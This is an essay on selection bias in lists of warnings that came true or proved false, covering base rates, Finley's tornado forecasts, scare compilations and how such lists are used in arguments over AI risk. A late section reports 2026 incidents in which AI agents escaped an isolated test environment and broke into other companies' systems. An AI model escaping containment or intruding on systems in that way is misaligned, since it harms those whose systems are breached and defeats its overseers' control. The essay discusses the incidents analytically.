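# Selection bias in lists of warnings that came true

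## Two kinds of list and the terms needed to judge them

People who have to judge a warning about a new danger often look at how earlier warnings turned out, and several authors have compiled lists for this purpose. One kind of list contains warnings that the authorities ignored and that proved right, and the other contains scares that came to nothing. A reader who reads only one kind will come away either alarmed or reassured, depending on which it is.

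The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a list of ignored warnings. Its fourteen case studies include asbestos, benzene and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and the British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. The agency hoped that such histories would help prevent harm from other hazards.

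*Facts versus fears* (Lieberman and Kwon, 1998), a booklet from the American Council on Science and Health, offers the opposite lesson. It reviews what its subtitle calls the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, beginning with a panic over cranberries just before Thanksgiving in 1959. The Council was founded in New York in 1978 to separate proven health risks from unfounded ones. When the booklet was released, the Council's president, Elizabeth Whelan, hoped it would help consumers stay level-headed "the next time a scare appears on the horizon" (American Council on Science and Health, 1998).

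Suppose a newspaper reports that a new food additive causes cancer. A reader with both publications can consult over forty past cases but still cannot tell how likely the report is to be true. A few terms help explain why.

In this report, a warning is a public claim, made before the outcome is known, that some activity or event will or may cause serious harm. A warning is vindicated if people later judge that the predicted harm was real, and a false alarm if they judge that it was not. "False alarm" implies no blame, since a person can have good reasons for a warning that turns out to be mistaken.

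A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. For the food additive, it might be all past warnings about food additives, about synthetic chemicals, or about anything new. The base rate is the frequency of an outcome within the reference class, which here is the fraction of warnings that proved true. There is no reason to expect the same base rate in all three classes, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which class is the right one.

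What counts as one case also matters. Asbestos is in both lists, but the European Environment Agency's case concerns people who breathed the dust, many of them at work, while the Council's cases concern asbestos in hair dryers and in schools. The first warning can be right while the others are wrong, so a judgment about whether "the warning about asbestos" was vindicated needs to specify which warning. Perchloroethylene, a solvent, is in the Council's list because of a scare at a Harlem school and in the second volume of the Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) because it contaminated drinking water. DDT is also in both lists, but its title in each doesn't specify a particular setting or source of exposure.

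### Four outcomes and two shares

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether someone gives a warning and whether the harm is real. A household smoke detector can illustrate each one.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Vindicated warning: the alarm sounds and the kitchen is on fire | False alarm: the alarm sounds because of burnt toast |
| **No warning** | Miss: the battery is flat and the house burns | Correct negative: a quiet night without a fire |

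Weather forecasters use the same table. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) calls a vindicated warning a "hit" and uses the names above for the other three categories.

The table helps separate two quantities that people often confuse, probably because both have the number of vindicated warnings as their numerator. Dividing that number by all warnings (the top row) gives the share of warnings that prove true. Dividing it by all harms (the left-hand column) gives the share of real harms that somebody warned of.

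The share of disasters that someone warned of and the share of warnings that came true can differ by almost any amount. A sensitive smoke detector might sound twenty times in ten years, nineteen times for toast and once for the only fire. It warned of every fire, but only 5 percent of its warnings were true. A less sensitive detector might sound for two fires, miss eight others, and never give a false alarm. All of its warnings were true, but it warned of only 20 percent of the fires. The observation that nearly every great disaster had a person who saw it coming is about the share of disasters that were warned of. It does not follow that people who say they see a disaster coming are nearly always right.

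In 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado predictions for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) gives his record as follows.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
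| Finley predicted no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 100 warnings proved true 28 times, which means he had warned of 55 percent of the 51 tornadoes. People were at first impressed that he was right in 2,708 of his 2,803 predictions, or over 96 percent, counting both "tornado" and "no tornado". Critics pointed out within weeks that this figure was worthless as a measure of skill, because someone who knew nothing about tornadoes would have scored 98.2 percent by predicting "no tornado" every time.

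The critics' point applies to anyone proud of a record of not being fooled. Where harm is rare, a person who dismisses every warning will usually be right, without having examined any of them. Had the public ignored all 100 of Finley's tornado warnings, it would have been right 72 times and unprepared for 28 tornadoes.

Warnings can be informative even when few of them come true. Tornadoes occurred in just under 2 percent of the cases for which Finley made a prediction, so if he had issued his 100 warnings at random, about two would have come true. Instead 28 did, which Ebert and Milne calculate is about fifteen times the number expected by chance. When he predicted no tornado, the probability of one was under 1 percent. His warnings were therefore well worth having, even though most were false alarms. A good warning system may also produce false alarms by design. Ebert and Milne cite the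 meteorologist Allan Murphy, who noted that forecasters of rare and severe events tend to warn too often because most people consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

These figures also depend on the choice of reference class. The frequency of tornadoes is 2 percent if the class is all of Finley's predictions and 28 percent if it is only his warnings. The second figure, the number of warnings that came true divided by the total number of warnings, is the counterpart of the base rate wanted for public warnings. Finley could supply it because he had recorded every prediction, including the wrong ones, and so knew the denominator.

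Public warnings about chemicals or machines are harder to score than Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley said "no tornado" 2,703 times, and each time can go into the table. Nobody issues a daily statement that a chemical or machine is harmless, so for public warnings the bottom right-hand cell has no obvious size. Neither of the two shares uses that cell, but Ebert and Milne point out that without it, it is hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell whether a set of warnings did better than chance. One can still ask the more modest question of what share of warnings proved true, but answering it requires a full count of the top row.

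Neither publication supplies a base rate. The Agency's cases come from the top left-hand cell of the table and the Council's from the top right. A rate calculated by combining them would be meaningless, because it would depend on how many cases each publisher chose to include. The Agency's fourteen vindicated warnings and the 27 false alarms in the Council's 2004 edition would imply that about a third of warnings prove true. If the Agency had also commissioned chapters on thalidomide, lead and the Aral Sea, which it mentions as further disasters it did not examine, the figure would have risen to 39 percent even though no more warnings had come true.

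Most of the cases that the Agency calls "false negatives" are vindicated warnings in the table above, not misses. The Agency uses the term for cases in which governments treated something as harmless when it was not. In most of these, somebody had given a warning and others failed to act on it. A miss is a harm that nobody warned of, and the Agency was unlikely to collect many of those, since it asked each author to find the date of the first credible early warning.

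### The list of scares as a genre

One of the best-known lists of empty scares comes from the American Council on Science and Health. Its named authors are Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon, the Council's coordinator of epidemiology. The Council first published it in May 1997 and kept revising it after Lieberman died that year. The Council's board of over 250 scientific advisors nominated the scares for the third edition, in 1998. The fourth edition, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (2004), covers scares from cranberries in 1959 to PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) in farmed salmon in 2003–4, including saccharin, hair dyes, Three Mile Island and electric blankets.

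To their credit, the compilers state how they chose which scares to include. Each scare had to have received widespread public attention in its day and run its course "to closure in terms of public and regulatory response". They left out the breast implant controversy because it was still going on.

The rule has a further condition, given in the title, that the scare must have been unfounded. The Council's introduction contrasts unfounded scares with "real, proven health risks such as cigarettes". The warning about cigarettes also received a good deal of public attention, but it could never have entered the list because it was true.

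This would be harmless if the Council used its list only as a collection of cautionary tales. But in *Facts Versus Fears* it also looks for features that the scares share, such as a reliance on tests in which rodents receive huge doses, or a fear of synthetic chemicals as such. Whelan called these features "hallmarks" of unfounded scares. A hallmark must be more common among unfounded scares than among sound warnings, and a list made up only of unfounded scares cannot show that. Vindicated warnings may have relied on rodent tests just as often. The American Council on Science and Health's *Five Decades of Health Panics Surveyed by Science Group* (2004), a press release for the fourth edition, goes further, stating that such panics are "almost never based on good scientific evidence". The list cannot support that claim about frequency because it does not give the total number of panics, including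 those that were well founded.

The closure condition also looks looser in practice than on paper. The September 2004 edition includes the 2002 scare over acrylamide in potato chips and the salmon scare, which was at most about a year old. It dates the scare over vaccines and autism "1998-", with no closing year. It counts the alarm over cellular phones as finished, although the European Environment Agency still listed mobile phones and brain tumours among its emerging issues in 2013. The Council may well have been right about all of these, but it seems to have treated a scare as closed once its compilers had made up their minds.

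Who compiles a list therefore matters. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported from internal documents that corporations and large private foundations provided 58 percent of donations to the Council in the second half of 2012. That was years after the fourth edition, and donors have no effect on whether cranberries are dangerous. But funding is a reason to ask which scares the compilers thought of and which they didn't. The same question applies to the Agency, which acknowledged that most of its authors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole.

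The Pessimists Archive is in the same genre but is lighter in tone and covers a wider range of subjects. It is a website and newsletter, with a history podcast of the same name, devoted to "fears of old things when they were new", such as alarm over novels, bicycles, telephones and jazz. Its creator, the writer Louis Anslow, told Bored Panda in *Fear Of Old Things When They Were New* that he began it out of frustration with cynicism about new technologies, and that he finds his clippings by searching scanned newspapers online. Readers may also contribute clippings. Its listed supporters back it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress".

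Its stated purpose is to archive the history of technophobia and moral panics, and it gives no rule for what to do with a warning that came true. A filter is apparent in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018), by Jason Feifer, who hosted the podcast. Feifer describes how he and Anslow spent years reading old predictions of doom about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". His examples include a Philadelphia park that banned phonographs for fear of injury to the ear, and a doctor who warned in 1896 that cycling could displace the uterus. He concludes that the track record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong" and that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted".

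But the innovations that everyone now takes for granted are ones that society has kept. If a product was so harmful that governments banned it, nobody takes it for granted, and a search that starts from familiar things will miss it. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019), a critique of the Archive, makes nearly this point. The podcast's first episode had asked, "Why can't we trust our own history?" The critique answers with leaded petrol, which caused widespread brain damage, and Freon, a refrigerant that attacked the ozone layer until an international agreement banned it. Both had been great commercial successes. The critique also imagines an "Optimists' Archive" of rosy predictions that failed. That archive would have the same defect, because its curators would also choose clippings by how things turned out.

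The two writers disagree on how to score the same warning. Feifer recounts that a Princeton dean of the 1920s blamed the car for eroding moral standards, because young people could now drive off unchaperoned on Sundays, and he treats this as needless panic. The Quillette critic says that moralists of the period were right to expect the car to make casual sex easier, but wrong to think a good society could not survive it. Anyone counting such a warning first has to decide whether the predicted harm was the behaviour or the moral collapse that was supposed to follow from it.

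Despite this, Pessimists Archive remains popular as a guide to the present. It displays endorsements from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called it "invaluable" for putting today's panics over technology in perspective, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has used it to argue against current fears of AI.

Other compilers have used different criteria. Callahan (2011) collected fifty health scares that caught the public's attention and then faded. Her publisher describes them as a mixture of "real and perceived" threats, so a scare did not have to be false to be included. Wikipedia's *List of health scares* has the broadest criteria. Its editors include widely reported stories about the danger of something, whether later research confirmed the link, refuted it or settled nothing. In principle, that rule leaves room for both cells of the top row. However, it excludes every warning that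 the newspapers never took up, and volunteers add entries as they happen to think of them.

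## How past warnings are used to argue about AI

Both kinds of list appear in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Sceptics cite fears that came to nothing, and people who take the danger seriously cite harms that experts at the time had dismissed. Few of these past cases have anything to do with AI, so both arguments depend heavily on the inference from those cases to AI.

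### The argument from overestimated risks

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, the investor who endorsed the Pessimists Archive, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he described as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He cited the Archive as proof of this pattern and said there was "a full-blown moral panic about AI right now".

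Later that month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same kind of evidence in a debate in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), was that AI research poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing because people would lose their memory, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. Bengio objected that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years earlier, and he too referred to the Archive.

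Written out as steps, the argument is short:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. Therefore people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The conclusion would be reasonable if the first premise were true and AI were a typical new technology, but the evidence for the first premise is weak. Like the familiar innovations that Feifer chose, writing, printing, trains and radio survived because they proved safe enough. People who warned against airships for mass transport were right, so nobody mentions airships as an example of needless fear. Drawing conclusions about all technologies from the ones that survived is survivorship bias. The examples support only a narrower premise, that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe, which is nearly true by definition. To apply that premise to AI, one would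 already have to know that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute.

Andreessen is more careful than this reconstruction suggests. He concedes in the a16z essay that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He also argues separately that AI will not decide to kill anyone, because it is not alive and has no goals. But he defines a moral panic as irrational by nature, so anyone who calls a fear a moral panic is assuming that it is excessive and cannot use the label as evidence that it is.

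Andreessen's examples of failed warnings are better on jobs, because the prediction is the same each time. That makes the old cases easier to compare with the new one than Socrates's warning is. He writes that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines since the mechanical loom. He adds two recent rounds of fear, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and notes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue: higher productivity lowers prices, and people spend what they save on other things that somebody has to produce. Readers can dispute that mechanism on its merits, which they can't do with a list of past warnings.

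The old panics may also have been less extreme than the argument requires. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a *New York Times* conference that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". One writer who worries about AI looked for such claims and found none. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. In 1889, New Yorkers demanded that the lighting companies bury their overhead wires after watching a lineman die on one. Neither group was predicting the end of the world, and the New Yorkers were right that the wires were dangerous.

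Ben Landau-Taylor reached a similar view of the period from the opposite side of the debate, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He thinks the fear of AI is the latest in a series of popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. But he found no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light entered daily life. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. He dates the first such popular fear to the years after the First World War. If he is right, the relevant reference class is much smaller than Andreessen's and contains neither trains nor radio.

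Landau-Taylor's own argument is less vulnerable to the survivorship objection, because he selects predictions by their popularity, and true predictions can be popular too. His series runs from aerial bombing through nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion and nuclear winter to global warming. He writes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". He also grants that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately, so he uses the series as a reason to demand a complete argument, not as a refutation. His list still has a selection problem, because nobody would be left to add a prediction of human extinction that came true.

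Another defence of the sceptics accepts that many technologies were dangerous at first. One commenter on the survivorship objection replied that there are far more wrong ways than right to build almost anything, and that engineers find the right ones by trial and correction. Engines have set every type of vehicle on fire, and builders responded with firewalls and fire suppression systems, which even combat jets carry despite the weight. LeCun made the same comparison in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet, saying that making AI safe is like making turbojets safe. He said that nobody could have done that in 1930, before turbojets existed, and that nobody has yet invented the design that human-level AI will need.

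This is a better argument than the list of scares, and it makes a different claim, that people can recover from their mistakes and learn from them. This can be true even if the warnings were right, as a warning that early engines would catch fire was. The two sides disagree about whether the claim holds for AI. The commenter who raised the point acknowledged this and listed what a believer in catastrophe would have to show: that people can build an AI with a massive advantage over humans, that it could run fast enough on hardware they can make, that it could obtain the resources to kill or disempower them, and that neither humans nor other AI systems could stop it (or that it could trick people into helping). Counting past scares cannot settle any of these points.

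### The same argument with the opposite examples

People who fear AI also cite past cases, often tobacco, leaded petrol and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom shortly before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. Their argument has the same three steps: people have often been wrong when they dismissed dangers or declared things impossible; people now dismiss the danger from AI; so they are probably wrong again. But the speaker chose these cases because the dismissals turned out to be wrong. Had Szilard failed, nobody would now remember Rutherford's remark. Other dismissals have proved correct, including those of every claimed perpetual motion machine.

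A few people on this side have tried to do better than pick examples. *Memetic Judo #1*, a set of replies to people who dismiss AI researchers as "doomsday prophets", concedes that the dismissal is a legitimate argument from past experience, though a weak one. It includes a tally by Will Petillo, who sets aside religious prophecies and considers only doomsday warnings that a large fraction of the relevant experts supported. This rule is sensible because one can apply it before knowing the outcome. Petillo comes up with four warnings, judges three of them true, and concludes that people should assume by default that the risk from AI is real.

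He admits he drew up the tally from memory, but says he did not deliberately cherry-pick. Four cases is a very small sample, and people remember some expert warnings far better than others. The scoring is also open to dispute, since Landau-Taylor considers the same four subjects and reaches the opposite conclusion on most of them.

| Warning | Petillo, in *Memetic Judo #1* | Landau-Taylor, in Palladium |
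|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | False, and not really a doomsday prediction | False |
| Damage to the ozone layer | True, but cooperation averted the harm | One of several pollution problems that industry was able to solve |
| Climate change | Probably true if people had done nothing; probably mostly averted | Real, but the fear of an uninhabitable planet has no scientific basis |
| Nuclear war | True, but averted so far, with near-misses | Devastating, but experts have no accepted case that it would end civilisation |

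The two men mostly agree about what happened, but they disagree about which version of each warning to score and whether a harm that people averted counts for or against the warning. Depending on those choices, the same history can support either conclusion about AI.

*The Doomers Were Right*, an online essay from October 2025, argued for the same side in a different way. It disputed the impression that people who predict doom have always been wrong, mostly using predictions of cultural and moral decline as examples. It argued that those who warned against new media and looser customs correctly foresaw what would change, and that by their own values something was lost. For example, people no longer recite poetry as they once did, or sing together for entertainment.

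Several commenters objected that these harms were too small to bear on AI. One said that the essay took its successful warnings from people who predict moral decline, while the fear of AI belongs with predictions of an apocalypse. Another listed failed predictions: the Rapture that some Christians had expected the month before, legal gay marriage leading to legal bestiality, and *Dungeons & Dragons* turning players into satanists. This commenter added that picking out wrong predictions and picking out right ones are equally poor ways to judge a new one, and that anyone who wants to rebut the claim that humans are biased towards apocalyptic thinking has to "actually collect some unbiased data".

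A defender replied that the essay was only pushing back against a vague impression, which should not require an airtight argument. That seems partly fair, since a single counterexample does refute the claim that doomsayers are always wrong. But few sceptics would defend that claim, and a handful of counterexamples does not refute the weaker claim that doomsayers are usually wrong. One commenter thought that the doomsayers had often mistaken a milestone in an existing trend for its start, so that what they predicted did happen, but not because of the thing they blamed.

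### Scott Alexander and the coffee argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has made the most thorough attempt to find something sound in these arguments. He had read a Twitter thread that described how people once feared coffee and suggested that the fear of AI is equally silly. Alexander worries about AI, and he says he has met this kind of argument a hundred times. He always gives the obvious answer, that people have also worried about things that did happen, and his opponents always seem surprised.

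Alexander first looks for a general principle that would support the argument. One candidate is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people who argue this way also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that doomsday prophecies have a terrible record, since the world has never ended. But the people who warned of overpopulation and global cooling expected many deaths, not everyone's, and mass deaths on that scale have occurred, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Neither principle covers the example of coffee. Without a principle, Alexander says, the argument is no better than concluding that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

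Alexander then finds that he has fallen for the same kind of argument himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard saw how to make one. Alexander had thought this a helpful caution against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is impossible. Put unkindly, though, the argument is that people were once wrong to call something impossible, so they may be wrong about this too. He cannot see how this is any better than the argument about coffee.

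Alexander doubts that either example is even a reason for humility. Someone who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to become less confident after hearing that somebody else won. One example can refute only a claim of complete certainty, and hardly anyone makes such a claim about AI.

Alexander takes most seriously the reading that the speaker wants to remind the audience of cases it already knows. The moral panic over coffee is one of many, like those over marijuana and violent video games, and Rutherford is one of many confident experts who were wrong. But the audience also knows of many cases on the other side. He lists tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda, and the tensions in Europe before 1914, all of which people worried about too little until the damage was well under way. He concludes that anyone who invokes the list of panics must first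 show that panics are more common than cases of people ignoring real dangers, and that anyone who cites Rutherford must show that mistaken claims of impossibility outnumber correct ones. He puts the prospects of showing either somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and he admits that insisting on it would rule out more than 90 percent of public argument.

His demand is of the right kind, but meeting it would not quite be enough to find the base rate of true warnings. Suppose people had made 100 warnings, of which 60 were false alarms that the public believed, 10 were true but neglected, and 30 were true and acted on. Panics would then be six times as common as neglect, yet 40 percent of the warnings would have been true. The ratio between the two errors shows which way the public tends to err, but the base rate must also count the 30 true warnings that people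 acted on.

In his last attempt, Alexander considers how a single fact can be evidence. Someone arguing that Russia will defeat Ukraine might mention that Russia has good tanks. If a war involves a hundred factors and the speaker was looking for ones that favour Russia, the tanks show only that Russia leads on at least one of them, which everyone could have guessed. If the speaker came across the fact by chance, it is slight evidence, because it resembles a random draw. Similarly, the coffee example would be slight evidence if it came from an unbiased survey of everything people have ever worried about. Alexander thinks that even then it would matter little compared with direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous.

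He ends by admitting that he still doesn't understand why people find the argument convincing, and asks readers to tell him if they catch him using it. In a footnote he adds that coffee may not be a good example of a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would help people plan revolutions, and people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

### The charge of crying wolf

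At the conference where Guo spoke, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose made a separate complaint about AI safety advocates. He said they had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". In principle, this charge deserves more attention than the story about coffee, because the advocates' own record on AI is better evidence of their judgment than the record of seventeenth-century kings.

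An accusation of crying wolf holds only if somebody predicted a harm that then failed to occur when it was due. The writer who had looked into trains and electricity examined several published accusations and found that none cited such a prediction. The best-known public statements of 2023, including an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to twenty years, so nobody can call that estimate wrong before 2043. OpenAI did delay the release of its early language model GPT-2, but because of concerns about misinformation and similar misuse, not because it thought the model might end the world.

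The writer then asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had already failed. No reply met that standard, though some came close. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed treating models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations as a potential threat to human existence if their goals went badly wrong. Meta had probably already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. The protest group StopAI had reportedly demanded the deletion of all models above the same threshold and then removed the demand from its website, but the writer could not verify this. The writer called The Future Society's threshold a mistake but not a failed prediction, because asking for a precaution is different from predicting the harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has used the fable of the boy who cried wolf to make the same point. He says that because the critics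 see no wolves, they tell people who propose posting a lookout to stop crying wolf.

That reply is sound but somewhat too convenient. Anyone who asks for strict controls on a class of models must think those models have some appreciable chance of doing great harm. When many such models come into use without causing that harm, that is evidence against the person's judgment, even though no prediction has failed. The search was also small. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers shared the writer's views. The search shows that the supposed failed predictions are hard to find, but they may still exist.

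Some warnings cannot be scored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings started much of the movement, declines to say when he expects the catastrophe, so there is no date by which his warning can be judged false. A commenter on the discussion, who put the chance of doom at about 90 percent, noted that people would accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survived, even though outcomes with a one-in-ten chance are not rare. Some advocates do set a deadline. The writer who made the search conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity does not appear within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

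Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that constant talk of imminent superhuman AI has drowned out calmer predictions and made the companies more powerful than they deserve to be. He does not deny the danger, and thinks that even ten or twenty years would be little time to prepare. His complaint does not depend on any prediction of catastrophe having failed, because it concerns the harm the alarm does before people know whether it was justified.

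### Claims of vindication in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the argument changed, because people could cite something AI systems had done. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without human supervision, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta then reported intrusions by their own agents.

Some writers treated these incidents as settling the matter. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares each incident to a cockroach in a kitchen, which is rarely the only one. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, a journalist recalls meeting Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in May and deciding not to write about his warning, which seemed premature at best. The journalist went back to Soares after the incidents, and he called what had happened "GPT's first felony".

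Others used more modest language. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives, called the intrusion a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Both descriptions imply that the harm these researchers fear most has not yet occurred.

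The incidents confirm one kind of warning, that AI systems would pursue a goal by means their makers had not intended and would get past the barriers around them. Andreessen assured readers in the a16z essay that AI is "controlled by people", which now looks too confident as a general description. But Soares's book is about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so the incidents cannot have tested the prediction in its title. They can still make that prediction more or less plausible, because they are evidence of how AI systems behave and how well companies contain them. Such evidence doesn't depend on anyone's record of past warnings, and it is more useful than any number of stories about coffee or tobacco.

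Several writers accept that the incidents were serious but dispute what they confirm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, also denies that any of the cases involved a rogue AI, and says this is why they should worry people. He notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the test and relied on the isolation, which failed. These accounts strongly support earlier warnings that companies would fail to contain their own systems, but give little support to warnings of a machine rebellion. Someone who chooses which warning to score only after the incidents can therefore count them as either a vindication or a false alarm.

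Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, rejects the conclusion about extinction more directly. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other AI systems to defend them. He is more afraid of what people will do to each other with AI. He does not base this argument on past scares, but he does mention that he was an early enthusiast for smartphones and social media, and now thinks they may have done much less good on balance than he first believed. Lists of needless panics about technology rarely include optimists who changed their minds.

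A last group of critics denies that the alarm is sincere. The Nation quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls it "doom trolling", meaning that companies advertise the danger of their products to convince investors that the products are powerful. The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of AI taking over the world is a form of hype. The magazine replies that an employee who denounces his company as he leaves is unlikely to be marketing it, and that the public has become warier. The share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. A company can profit from a danger that is real, so neither the accusation nor the reply settles whether the warnings are true.

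The largest claim, that AI will kill all humans, remains open. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If humanity survives the decade, that will not prove him wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain. Testing whether such estimates are accurate would require many of them, made by the same people about events whose outcomes can be checked.

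## What a list of vindicated warnings leaves out

People can list only the warnings they remember or can look up. If they remember vindicated warnings better than false alarms, they will overestimate how reliable warnings are in general. A short formula gives the size of the error.

Let p be the base rate of true warnings. Let a be the chance that people remember a vindicated warning, and b the chance that they remember a false alarm. Of all warnings, a fraction pa are true and remembered, and a fraction (1 − p)b are false and remembered. Among the remembered warnings, the share of true ones is therefore

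pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that people have issued 200 warnings and 20 of them came true, a base rate of 10 percent. If people remember 90 percent of the vindicated warnings and 5 percent of the false alarms, they will remember 18 true warnings and 9 false ones. Anyone who treats those 27 warnings as the full set will estimate the base rate at 67 percent.

Someone else may do the opposite and remember many silly scares but almost no real dangers. The table shows both people, along with a third who forgets 90 percent of both.

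| | True warnings | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 warnings | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Remembered, if a = 0.9 and b = 0.05 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| Remembered, if a = 0.05 and b = 0.9 | 1 | 162 | 0.6% |
| Remembered, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The person with the worst memory gets the right answer because forgetting doesn't distort the estimate when it affects true and false warnings equally. Among all 200 warnings, the odds (the number of true warnings for each false one) are 1 to 9. Among the 27 that the alarmed person remembers, they are 2 to 1, which is 18 times as high. In general, memory multiplies the true odds by a/b, which here is 0.9/0.05, or 18.

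Recovering the base rate from a list requires dividing by a/b again, and nobody knows the value of a/b for public warnings. If two-thirds of the warnings in a record are true, the base rate could be 10 percent (if a/b is 18), 67 percent (if a/b is 1) or 97 percent (if a/b is 1/18). A longer list doesn't help if the compilers keep collecting in the same way.

A real disaster leaves victims, lawsuits and new laws, which probably keep the warning in memory, while a false alarm may leave only a few newspaper articles. But some false alarms are so absurd that people enjoy retelling them. The ratio probably differs by subject, and it could well be on opposite sides of 1 for industrial chemicals and bicycles.

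### A case in which the forgotten results are on file

Medical researchers have measured something very like a and b. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register the relevant trials in advance, so the agency has the results even of trials that never appear in a journal. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* used the FDA's files to follow 105 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published (98 percent), compared with 25 of the others (48 percent).

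Here a/b is about 2, far less extreme than in the invented example, but the effect is still visible. Half of the trials were positive, compared with 68 percent of the 77 that were published.

The formula also leaves out misreporting. Journal articles presented ten of the 25 published negative trials as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one. A reader who trusted the articles would have counted 62 positive trials out of 77, or 81 percent. In five more articles, the abstract concluded that the treatment worked although the trial was negative. Someone compiling a list of warnings can make the same two errors, by overlooking a false alarm or by recording it as a vindicated warning.

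### Drowned sailors and missing bombers

The problem is much older than clinical trials. Cicero tells a story about Diagoras, a fifth-century BC Greek poet reputed to be an atheist. Someone showed him the pictures that shipwreck survivors had hung in a temple in thanks for their rescue, and asked whether he still denied the power of the gods. Diagoras asked where he could see the pictures of those who had drowned.

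In the formula, b is zero here because drowned sailors could not hang pictures. The share of successes on the temple wall is therefore 100 percent, whether nearly every sailor who prayed survived or only one in a thousand did.

Francis Bacon retold the story in his *Novum Organum* of 1620. IML Donaldson points out in *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations* (James Lind Library) that Bacon made Diagoras's question more specific by asking about people who died after they had called on the gods. This limits the denominator to people who prayed. Sailors who drowned without praying are no evidence against prayer, just as a disaster that nobody predicted is no evidence against the people who make predictions.

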